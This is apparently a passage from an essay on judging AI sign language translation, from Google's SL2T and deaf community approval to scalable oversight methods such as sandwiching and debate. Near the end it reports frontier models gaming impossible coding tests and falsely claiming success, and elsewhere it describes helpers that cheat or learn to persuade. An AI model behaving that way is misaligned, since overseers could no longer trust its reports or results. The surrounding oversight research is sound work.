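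Distrust can also lower scores, because a judge who wants the project to fail may mark harshly, perhaps without meaning to. To test for this, the company could record a skilled deaf signer, have the avatar reproduce those movements, and mix these clips with the machine translations. A judge who can't tell the two kinds of clip apart can't single out the machine translations for low scores. If the judge scores everything low, the problem may be the avatar's appearance or the judge's opinion of avatars, and the company should ask the judge about both.

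The company should also publish how many people it invited, how many refused, and any reasons they gave. People may be more willing to help if they can criticize the system without having their names attached to it. Taking part tends to raise people's opinion of avatars, so approval from the company's own volunteers deserves some caution.

### Google puts sign-to-text on phones

On August 12, 2026, Google DeepMind announced that SL2T would let deaf people sign to their phones. They can sign wherever they would otherwise type in Gboard, Google's keyboard app, including to search the web or instruct Google's AI assistant. They can also sign replies instead of typing them in Live Transcribe, which captions speech. The service began by translating American Sign Language into English on the Pixel 11.

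The phone sends Google only the signer's pose, not the video, and Google returns text while the person is still signing. SL2T learned from more than 100,000 hours of data in over 50 sign languages. About a quarter of the data was American Sign Language, which leaves an average of about 1,500 hours for each of the others. Google DeepMind found that training on many languages together worked better than training on one. The team also worked on one-handed signing, since the other hand may be holding the phone, and on left-handed signers, who make up about a tenth of all signers.

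Google started with sign-to-text, which partly addresses the complaint that developers treat deaf people only as an audience. Keeping the video on the phone helps protect the privacy of users, but not of the people whose signing went into the training data. Google DeepMind says it collected data with deaf partners, but its announcement does not break down the 100,000 hours by source.

SL2T scored 70 BLEURT on the FLEURS-ASL benchmark, higher than any previous system, without training on the benchmark. A native deaf signer's translations, the benchmark's sentence-level human baseline, scored 64.6. The two scores may not cover exactly the same sentences. Even if they do, they are weak evidence that SL2T understands American Sign Language better than a native signer, because BLEURT compares translations with the original English from Wikipedia, and a model may be better at guessing Wikipedia's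 wording.

Users need to know how often the system changes the meaning of a message, and the announcement gives no figure for that. Google DeepMind points out errors in two of the five sample translations, including the bird of prey that "eats grey". Five chosen examples can't establish an error rate, but the list of remaining weaknesses is useful: rare signs, fast fingerspelling, passive constructions, signs that depict shapes and movements, and tense without context.

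Google DeepMind also tested the features with deaf users, who found signing faster, more natural and more delightful than typing in English. This is good evidence that the testers liked the product, but Google doesn't say in the announcement how many there were or how it chose them. Enthusiasts are the most likely people to volunteer for early testing.

Deaf people had real influence on the project. Sam Sepah, a deaf Google employee, conceived it, and deaf experts helped to assess its impact. Google also set up the AI Sign Language Advisory Committee, which includes deaf organizations and specialists from around the world, and wrote an impact report with it on what SL2T can and can't do. Google DeepMind says affected communities "directly influence our development priorities", which is valuable but gives them less authority than the power to stop a release would.

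The joint report restricts this version to low-stakes situations. Now Toronto's *‘This is what AI should be used for’* lists messaging, online searches, note-taking and casual conversation as the intended uses, and says that the tool is not meant to replace qualified interpreters. It also reports that Google acknowledges the model can struggle with regional signs, grammatical details and facial expressions. The article quotes praise from Reddit users, but one of them recommends the feature for "deaf and or mute people", a phrase that someone from the deaf community seems unlikely to use.

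### How low are the stakes?

The permitted uses are mostly types of app, but the type of app doesn't determine how serious a mistake is. A message can be about dinner or chest pain, and a web search can be for a film or the maximum dose of a painkiller. An assistant that can carry out tasks might book the wrong flight. To follow the restriction, users have to judge the stakes of each message themselves. Most people can do this, but not always before they have started signing.

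The restriction also gets lost as the news spreads. In August, Glenn (2026) put it in the headline, *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’*. By December 1, Google was extending the feature to certain Samsung, Motorola and older Pixel phones, and Schenck (2026), in *Google expands Gboard’s sign language interpreter to new Pixel, Samsung, and Motorola*, told readers that their phone was ready to be their "on-demand ASL interpreter". A hospital manager who had read only that article could reasonably question why the hospital still paid for human interpreters.

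### Checking a message before sending it

Gboard users can read the English text and correct it before they send it, which is an excellent safeguard for someone who reads English well. For example, a user might sign a sentence about coming on Thursday while shaking their head, to say that they are not coming. If SL2T misses the headshake, the text will read "I'm coming on Thursday", and the user will see at once that it is wrong.

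A user who struggles with English may not notice mistakes in the preview of a translated message. If one message in ten has a serious mistake, users who read English well and catch 90 percent of those mistakes will send one wrong message in a hundred. Users who catch only 30 percent will send seven. The preview protects this second group least, even though many of them have the most to gain from signing instead of typing.

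Such users may also write unclear messages when they type. But the other person will usually ask what they meant if the English is garbled, and has no reason to ask if a mistranslation reads clearly, like "I'm coming on Thursday." The phone could show dates, numbers and yes-or-no answers as pictures for the signer to confirm. It could also sign the message back, but like any back-translation, this might hide the mistake.

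In a face-to-face conversation, the signer may not have time to check a translation before the other person reads it. According to *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11* (Yuan, 2026), the translation appears in real time on the phone's outer display.

### Can a paid adviser say no?

Companies should pay deaf advisers. Unpaid work would exclude people who can't afford it, and the European Union of the Deaf rightly demands fair pay for signers who supply data. But advisers who hope for another contract have a reason to approve the company's work.

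Suppose the railway company's avatar has an even chance of being good enough. An independent judge approves 90 percent of good systems and 20 percent of bad ones, so approval from this judge raises the chance that the avatar is good to 82 percent. An adviser who wants to keep the job approves 95 percent of good systems and 60 percent of bad ones, so approval from this adviser raises the chance to only 61 percent. If either one rejects the avatar, the chance that it is bad is 89 percent. Pressure to approve can therefore make approval weaker evidence without making rejection any less informative.

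The limitations stated in the joint impact report are more convincing than Google's praise for its model, because a company has a commercial reason to leave limitations out. It also has a legal reason to include them, so they are not purely a sign of candor. A joint report is also weaker as evidence because the committee and the company would have found it awkward to disclose any disagreement about whether to release SL2T in a document they wrote together.

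Deaf organizations face similar questions. The British Deaf Association says it has no vested interest in AI. Signly, a sign language translation company, supported the European Union of the Deaf's report through a fellowship. The report discloses this and attributes its opinions to the organization and the author. Frankie Picron, the organization's executive director, also co-wrote the evaluation of the EASIER avatar.

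In such a small field, changing the terms of the work makes more sense than excluding everyone with a connection. A company can agree on the fee in advance, pay it through a third party whatever the verdict, and give up any right to block publication. The advisers also need to see the system's failures, because even an independent adviser can't give an informed verdict after watching only a demonstration.

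### Must the community approve?

The British Deaf Association expects deaf signers to be "primary, non-tokenistic decision-makers" on everything that concerns their language and community. It accepts that no community legally owns its language, but claims a moral authority over it. A stronger position would be that nobody else may approve a system at all. The argument for it might go like this:

1. Deaf signers bear most of the harm if a system mistranslates, displaces interpreters or damages their language.
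2. Deciding whether a system is good enough means weighing those harms against the benefits, and no accuracy score can do that.
3. People who bear most of a harm are entitled to decide whether to risk it.
4. Nobody outside the community can decide for them, because outsiders don't know the language and often profit from a yes.
5. Therefore only the deaf signing community may approve a system.

Premise 1 is mostly true, but hearing people can be harmed too. If a system mistranslates a deaf witness, a hearing defendant may go to prison. The British Deaf Association itself wants these systems to work for non-signers. A court or hospital therefore has its own duty to reject a bad system, even if deaf representatives would accept it.

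Premise 2 seems right. An avatar that signs 95 percent of platform changes correctly may be acceptable next to a display board but unacceptable where passengers have no other source of information. A statistician can estimate the avatar's accuracy, but can't decide for passengers how many missed trains they should accept.

Premise 3 is convincing for individuals but more complicated for groups. A deaf person who uses SL2T to text a friend is taking a personal risk, and it is hard to see why anyone else should be able to forbid it. But a hospital that stops booking interpreters decides for every deaf patient, including those who would never have agreed, so its decision calls for some kind of collective approval rather than individual consent alone.

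Premise 4 is only partly true. Hearing interpreters know the language, and many would lose work if the translations were approved, but deaf translators may lose work too. Many deaf signers also can't compare a translation with the English original. Passengers who don't read English well have as much right as anyone to decide what risk of error is acceptable, but they need qualified judges, deaf or hearing, to tell them what the errors are and how large the risk is.

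So the argument is a stronger case for a veto over institutional use than for sole authority. Approval by deaf representatives may be necessary, but it can't be sufficient, because a translation they approve can still give the wrong platform number. Their approval shouldn't relieve the company of responsibility either. The British Deaf Association asks who would be liable for a mistranslation, and representatives would be wise to get an answer before they approve anything. Otherwise, a company whose avatar caused harm could use their approval to avoid blame.

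Deaf people disagree with one another, so even a veto would require deciding who holds it. A young signer in London may welcome an avatar that an older signer elsewhere finds hard to follow, and deafblind people may not be able to use it at all. A simple majority could approve a system that fails the same minority every time. It would be safer to assess the system separately for each group and keep human services for those it fails.

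There are also few representatives, and some are far removed from the people they speak for. The World Federation of the Deaf represents about 70 million people through organizations in 136 countries, according to Haraldsdóttir in *COSP17 Roundtable 1*. The *British Sign Language fourth report* describes the British government's advisory board of 17 people, most of whom use British Sign Language. The government chose the current members through open recruitment, which is better than picking familiar names, but the board has no statutory powers. Seventeen people also can't test every new product or represent every region and age group, but they could set the conditions for approval and leave the testing to larger panels.

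The most serious objection is that delay hurts people too. In the hospital example, even the weaker system would make 80 more of every 1,000 appointments successful if the hospital used it only where there was no interpreter. Patients who now pass notes to a doctor would go without that help while a committee spent two years reaching a perfect decision. But the committee might hesitate because the same system would do harm if the hospital used it to replace interpreters.

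Representatives could approve it only for appointments without an interpreter. But the hospital partly controls how many of those there are, because it could stop trying to book interpreters. As a condition of approval, the hospital would have to record its attempts to find an interpreter, let patients wait for one if they preferred, and publish the number of interpreter bookings each year. The approval would end if bookings fell while the number of deaf patients stayed the same, and the hospital couldn't explain why.

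## What scarce judges imply for scalable oversight

Deaf representatives can set sensible conditions for a translation system only if someone can tell them how often it gets the meaning wrong. For some village sign languages, there may be nobody who can. AI safety researchers have studied an extreme version of this problem because they expect it to arise in other kinds of AI work.

### A language without translators

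In *unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines training a language model on plenty of text in English and in Klingon, an alien language. None of the Klingon text comes with a translation, and nobody speaks both languages. The model becomes fluent in both, so it has probably learned, in some sense, what the Klingon sentences mean. The difficulty is training it to convey what it has learned as well as it can, including by indicating when it is unsure.

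Developers often train models by having people compare two outputs and rewarding the better one. Here, people would compare two English explanations of a sentence they can't read. They would tend to reward the more convincing one, and the model would learn to be convincing.

Having two models debate in front of a human judge doesn't easily solve this. Suppose one claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success." The judge could look at sentences containing the word, but each is only weak evidence, and the judge would first have to know what the rest of the sentence means. The models may not be able to cite their evidence either, just as someone fluent in Spanish can't list all the texts that taught them a word.

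An overseer who knows only English could still check whether the translations are grammatical and make sense together. If a Klingon text describes something observable, such as a storm on a known date, the overseer could check that too. These checks would expose a translator that makes everything up, but probably not one that always turns "great success" into "minor success."

Christiano suggests testing explanations by how well they help people make predictions. A helper model explains Klingon phrases, a person uses the explanations to guess the next Klingon word, and training rewards the helper when the guesses are right. The same helper then assists the person in judging translations. One reader pointed out that the helper could cheat. If the text is a list of fruit and the next word is "pineapple", the helper could give the person the Klingon word, and the person would guess correctly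 without understanding the text. Christiano acknowledges that the method needs some way to favor honest explanations, and describes it as a vague hope.

### Checking whether the order makes sense

Nobody can supply a correct translation of whale communication, but *On Non-Interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a way to test a translator. The translator works on each turn in a whale conversation separately. A language model then compares the English turns in their original order with the same turns shuffled, and picks the order that reads more naturally. If the translator invents its output, the original order should win only about half the time. If it preserves meaning, questions will tend to come before their answers, and the original order should win more often.

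The researchers tried this on articles from ten small Wikipedias, including those in Lao, Tulu and Santali. Fifteen language models translated the first six paragraphs of each article one at a time. For comparison, another model scored every translation against the English version of the article. The two scores correlated at 0.54 for individual articles and 0.96 for the translators' averages. In ten languages that an AI had invented to be unlike human ones, the translators' averages correlated at 0.78.

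The test therefore looks good at ranking translators but much weaker at judging individual texts. The comparison scores also came from a model, although earlier studies had found its scores consistent with human ratings.

The paper also prints three translations of the same Santali article. One is about a religious text, one is about a railway line in Patna, and one is about children and wild animals. All three are readable, and a reader who sees only the English can't tell that the article is about the railway.

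The shuffle test can also fail a good translator or pass a bad one. If cows only ever call "I'm here. Where are you?", a perfect translation will read equally well in any order. If every turn begins with a number, a translator that understands only numbers could get a perfect score. Similarly, a sign-to-text system might do well on weather forecasts by recognizing only the greeting and the days of the week.

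Suppose a signer says that the 13:20 train is not running and that passengers should take the 14:20. A system that misses the headshake produces "The 13:20 is running. Passengers should take the 14:20." The sentences are still in a natural order, so the test is unlikely to penalize them.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues suggest in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) that learning to translate without matched texts may be feasible if the communication system is complex enough. Intuitively, a wrong dictionary might produce sensible translations of ten sentences but is unlikely to do so for ten million. A village sign language is complex enough, but nobody has recorded ten million sentences of one.

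Paradise and colleagues also calculate how much accuracy researchers would lose by only recording whales instead of running experiments, such as playing sounds and watching the response. If a recording costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment and the researchers spend only a quarter of the experimental budget, their translator would probably be at most about 0.05 worse, on an error scale from 0 to 1, than the best one that experiments could identify. That difference hardly matters while whale translation is crude, but an extra error in one of every twenty announcements would matter a great deal to a railway company. The calculation also assumes that researchers can already measure error without a judge.

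### Non-signers in the middle of an experiment

Bowman and colleagues describe a way to find out whether people can oversee an AI that knows more than they do. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and it is called "sandwiching" because the AI's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the AI without any help from experts, including anything experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts check the results. If the results are poor, the non-experts try another method. The goal is a method that works the first time, so that people can use it where no expert is available.

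Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with multiple-choice questions, using known answers in place of experts. Participants chatted with an AI assistant about exam questions, or about a long story they had only five minutes to read. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had scored unaided. These results come from only eight people. The researchers excluded one participant from each task who had done far better than the others without help and so might not count as a non-expert.

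Sign language translation suits sandwiching well. Non-signers are easy to find, and they can't draw on half-remembered school knowledge, as people can with exam questions. The experiment needs the scarce experts only at the end. Current avatars also have a suitable level of skill, since they sign better than a non-signer could but usually worse than a fluent person.

For example, a railway company could choose 200 clips of its avatar, some with deliberate errors, and have three signers rate each one. At the pace and pay in the Swiss study of deaf judges, this would take six hours of work in total and cost 240 dollars. Groups of non-signers would then decide which clips to release, each group using a different kind of AI help. The company could score every group against the same ratings, so testing more methods would take no extra time from the signers.

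The company should hold back some clips for a final test and try the winning method in another sign language. AI tools may help non-signers with American Sign Language because the tools learned from thousands of hours of it, but they may be useless for a language with only a few hours of video.

### Judging a language you can't read

Experiments with written languages give some idea of how the non-signers might do. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese to decide, for each of 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, whether they would give the Chinese translation to a patient who read only Chinese. Three bilingual physicians had already judged whether the translations were adequate and how much harm they could do.

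All the physicians first judged the translations without help. Then 30 saw a quality estimate, a program's rating of whether the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning. The other 35 saw a back-translation into English.

The quality estimates improved the physicians' decisions overall. The researchers scored each decision by whether it was right and how confident the physician was, so that confident mistakes cost the most. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality estimates, and only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation. But for several of the riskier sentences, back-translation was much better:

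| Instruction | Risk from the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Take two antibiotics at these doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

A physician who reads a back-translation can recognize a dangerous instruction, but the quality estimate doesn't draw on medical knowledge. The quality estimation program gave its top rating to two of the nine translations that carried at least moderate risk. Yet the physicians had more confidence in using the quality estimates in their work (2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for the translation system in the other group). If a hospital let its staff choose a tool, they might pick the one that misses more dangerous errors.

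*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested four kinds of help for judging translations. In the study, 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish decided whether translated COVID-19 guidance was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbor. Bilingual annotators judged ten of the 20 translations safe and ten unsafe. Participants judged each translation first without help, then with one of the four kinds.

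| Help | Correct decisions | Correct decisions changed to wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| A language model's explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

In the question-and-answer method, a language model wrote two or three questions about the English text and answered them twice, once from the original and once from a back-translation of the Spanish. Participants saw the answers side by side, so a mismatch showed them where to look. The method was not significantly better than back-translation alone, but it was better than the explanations, which seem to have led some people to abandon correct decisions.

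Guessing would have been right half the time, so even the best method left many errors. Participants were generally better at recognizing good translations than bad ones, although recognizing bad ones matters more for safety.

This kind of oversight could still save signers' time. Suppose an avatar gets 100 of 1,000 announcements wrong, and non-signers with AI help hold back 70 of those along with 150 good ones. These numbers are invented, but they are close to 76.5 percent accuracy on an even mix of good and bad announcements. A signer could check the 220 held back in just over two hours, instead of all 1,000 in ten. Those 220 would include 70 bad announcements, compared with about 22 in a random sample of the same size. But the other 30 bad announcements would still go out, and neither the non-signers nor the signer would know which ones they were.

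Those numbers apply to signing only if the tools work as well for it as for Spanish. They probably don't yet, because both of the better methods rely on back-translation, and translating signing back into text is much harder. The participants also knew the original text, as a railway employee using a signing avatar would. A hearing person who uses a sign-to-text system sees only the output. Ki and colleagues note that they have not tested that situation, and that back-translation would not suit it.

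### Research that makes people surer of a wrong answer

People who know that an AI is usually right may stop looking for its mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this with two experiments that used questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and an AI model chose the right one 75 percent of the time. Participants knew it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time."

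In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions before and after chatting with a model. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but always accepting the model's original answers would have given them 75 percent. The model had originally answered one of each person's four questions wrongly, and only 72 people (38 percent) ended up with the right answer to that question. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the chat and argued for it. In another 40, the participant noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both.

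Looking for contradictions would help less with a sign language model that had learned a wrong meaning from its training data, because the model would give that meaning every time.

Half the participants also read arguments for both answers, much like a short debate. This did not significantly raise their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others when the model was wrong.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions for at least $17.50 per question. They saw the model's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in one word, which according to the model meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other, so anyone could check by looking up the two words.

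The freelancers got 74 percent right. Those who also received the model's suggestions about what to research got 73 percent, as did a separate group of ten people who never saw the model's answers. After their research, people were on average more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong and useful research should have made them less confident. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took any confirmed detail as support for the whole answer.

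These models are old and the methods were simple, so better methods might still work. But the experiments cast doubt on the earlier success with exam questions. When Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data from that earlier work, they found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. A good strategy may have been to answer the questions they knew and accept the assistant's answers to the rest. Non-signers can't use that strategy to judge signing because they don't know any of the answers.

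A simple precaution is to have people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), two or three native speakers of each of four languages checked an AI judge's verdicts. They saw each verdict only after giving their own, and could answer "unsure" if they needed the source. A railway employee could likewise write down the platform number an avatar appears to sign before looking at the announcement, since someone who already expects a 4 is more likely to see one.

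### Who answers the smallest question?

Debate is meant to narrow a hard question to one small point that a human judge can settle. Decomposition breaks a hard task into parts that people can check one by one.

Both methods seem to fail at that last step when the output is in sign language. A non-signer can't tell whether a sign means MAYBE or SOMETIMES, and breaking the sentence into smaller pieces doesn't help. The question has to go to a signer, whose time is limited, or to another AI model, which may make the same mistake as the first. If so, the supply of signers limits the amount of oversight, however many AI helpers a company adds.

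Non-signers can check some details if signers have prepared the materials. With a chart of handshapes, a railway employee can check whether an avatar spelled "Hanover" correctly or signed a 4 instead of a 7. They can also see whether the avatar shook its head to mark negation. These checks are useful because many of the worst mistakes in announcements involve names, numbers or negation. A signer needs to make the chart only once, and employees can then use it for thousands of checks.

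The employee still depends on the signer for anything the chart leaves out. The employee can see a headshake but may not know which part of the sentence it negates. In a debate, one model's argument could be that the avatar signed a 7, and the other's could be that people in this region sign 4 that way. If the chart doesn't cover the region, the employee again has to choose the more convincing model.

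Debate could also save signers time on long material. A signer can rate a short announcement in 36 seconds, so debate would save little there, but checking an hour-long lecture takes at least an hour. If two models agree on everything except one half-minute passage, the signer could watch only that passage, about a hundredth of the lecture. This works only if the models don't agree on any mistakes.

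Recchia and colleagues report that in some experiments, people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. A fairer comparison is with an adviser that gives the answer it considers right. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method had done better than such an adviser.

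Some of the small questions may have no agreed answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, which is about using AI to research AI safety. They point out that existing methods assume one person can answer each part clearly and correctly, whereas some parts will be judgment calls on which experts differ. The deaf judges in Switzerland often disagreed about individual clips, so "Is this signing natural enough?" would remain hard to answer even after a debate had isolated it. Decomposition can still help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

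### When two models make the same mistake

Suppose a model mistranslates 100 of 1,000 announcements, and a second model checks them all. If the second model catches 80 percent of the errors regardless of their cause, it misses 20. A third model that catches 80 percent of those would leave four.

Now suppose half the errors come from a mistake in training data that all three models share, so the checkers never detect them. Then 60 errors get past the second model and 52 get past the third. Adding more models can't bring the number below 50, even though each additional approval makes an announcement seem safer.

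Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to commonly share errors because they often have the same underlying model, training data and training methods. They also argue that training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't. They support this with reasoning and examples, but don't measure how often different models make the same mistakes.

The problem gets worse when someone combines many pieces of evidence. Ten studies of whether a new AI system is safe might each have a 30 percent chance of missing a serious fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If they all rely on the same false assumption, it could be as high as 30 percent. The overall conclusion would then be badly wrong, even if the uncertainty reported in each study were correct.

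Training the checker independently is a good answer in principle. For sign languages, a checker from a second company may not be independent, because both companies may have used the same online videos and captions. A better checker would learn from different signers, with translations by different people. Collecting that data would also take signers' time, and small languages have the least material to divide between the translation system and its checker.

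Signers can measure the shared errors directly, which adding more models with the same flaw cannot do. In the example with three models, about 950 announcements pass every check, and 52 of those are wrong. A signer who watches a random 100 of the 950, which takes about an hour, should find around five errors. If they find none, the true error rate is probably below 3 percent.

### Learning from weaker teachers

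Weak-to-strong training is another way to address the shortage of judges. A weaker supervisor labels examples, a stronger model trains on the labels, and researchers test whether the model ends up more accurate than its supervisor. This can work if the model already has the relevant knowledge and the labels mainly show it what people want. In Christiano's example, the model already understands Klingon, so even rough labels might get it to translate honestly.

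Suppose non-signers with AI help label translations as good or bad and are right 75 percent of the time. A model trained on their labels is right 87 percent of the time, and one trained on signers' labels is right 95 percent of the time. The gap between the non-signers and the second model is 20 points, and the first model closes 12 of them, or 60 percent.

The result depends on the kind of mistakes the non-signers make. If their mistakes are random, they contain no pattern for the model to learn. But if the non-signers regularly approve questions signed without raised eyebrows, the model may learn to approve such questions too. It might also learn to prefer smooth movement to correct grammar.

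Telling these outcomes apart requires signers, because both the 87 and the 95 percent come from their judgments. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about AI safety research, where people may have to train a model on easy tasks and hope that it does well on hard ones. Checking whether it does requires someone who can judge the hard tasks.

Charts, AI helpers and weak labels can therefore each help a company oversee more translations with the same number of signers. But the company still needs signers to find out whether those methods work, and to check again when the avatar changes or the company adds another language.

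### Why a proof is easier to check

Advanced mathematics also has a shortage of judges. Only a handful of people may be able to follow a new proof in a specialized field, and Bowkis and colleagues note that AI models have written compelling but false proofs. But the shortage matters much less if the proof is in a formal language that a computer can check.

A proof checker is a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms or earlier steps according to fixed rules. If any step doesn't follow, the program rejects the proof. It makes no difference whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or whether the author was trying to deceive anyone. People can use the checker to know that a proof is correct without understanding the argument.

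Someone who knows the field still has to check that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. An AI could prove a theorem that looks like a famous one but has an extra condition that makes it easy to prove. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so there is much less to check.

Translation has no equivalent of the axioms. A sign's meaning depends on how signers use and understand it, which varies by region and changes over time. A program could check an avatar's signing against a written grammar, but signers would have to judge whether the grammar was right and whether a sentence that followed it was good.

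Other AI tasks fall at various points between these two:

| Task | What can show that the output is right | What is left for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker | Whether the statement matches the problem |
| Software | Tests, for the behavior they cover | Whatever the tests leave out |
| Sign language translation | A few fluent people | Most of the meaning, and all of the style |
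| Medical instructions in a language the doctor can't read | Bilingual clinicians | Whether an error could harm the patient |
| Whale translation | Indirect checks, such as the shuffle test | Nobody can yet judge the meaning |
| Evidence that a new AI system is safe | Nothing conclusive before people use it | How much each piece of evidence proves |

Software is harder to verify than mathematics, because programs can pass tests without doing what people want. Bowkis and colleagues cite results from two leading models, both released earlier in 2026, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of its attempts. A proof checker wouldn't accept either, but most software has no specification complete enough to use one.

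People can eventually judge some AI outputs by their results. Christiano gives the example of a model that recommends a business plan because of an intuition it can't justify. The owner can try the plan and see whether it makes money. But someone who judges AI only by such results may reward it for using harmful methods or tampering with the figures.

Waiting for the outcome is much more dangerous when the question is whether a powerful AI system is safe. Qualified judges are also harder to recruit, since experts disagree about what the evidence means. Bowkis and colleagues therefore suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge easily and other people can't. Sign language translation is one of those tasks. A method that can't help non-signers find a missing headshake probably shouldn't be used to decide whether to release such a system.
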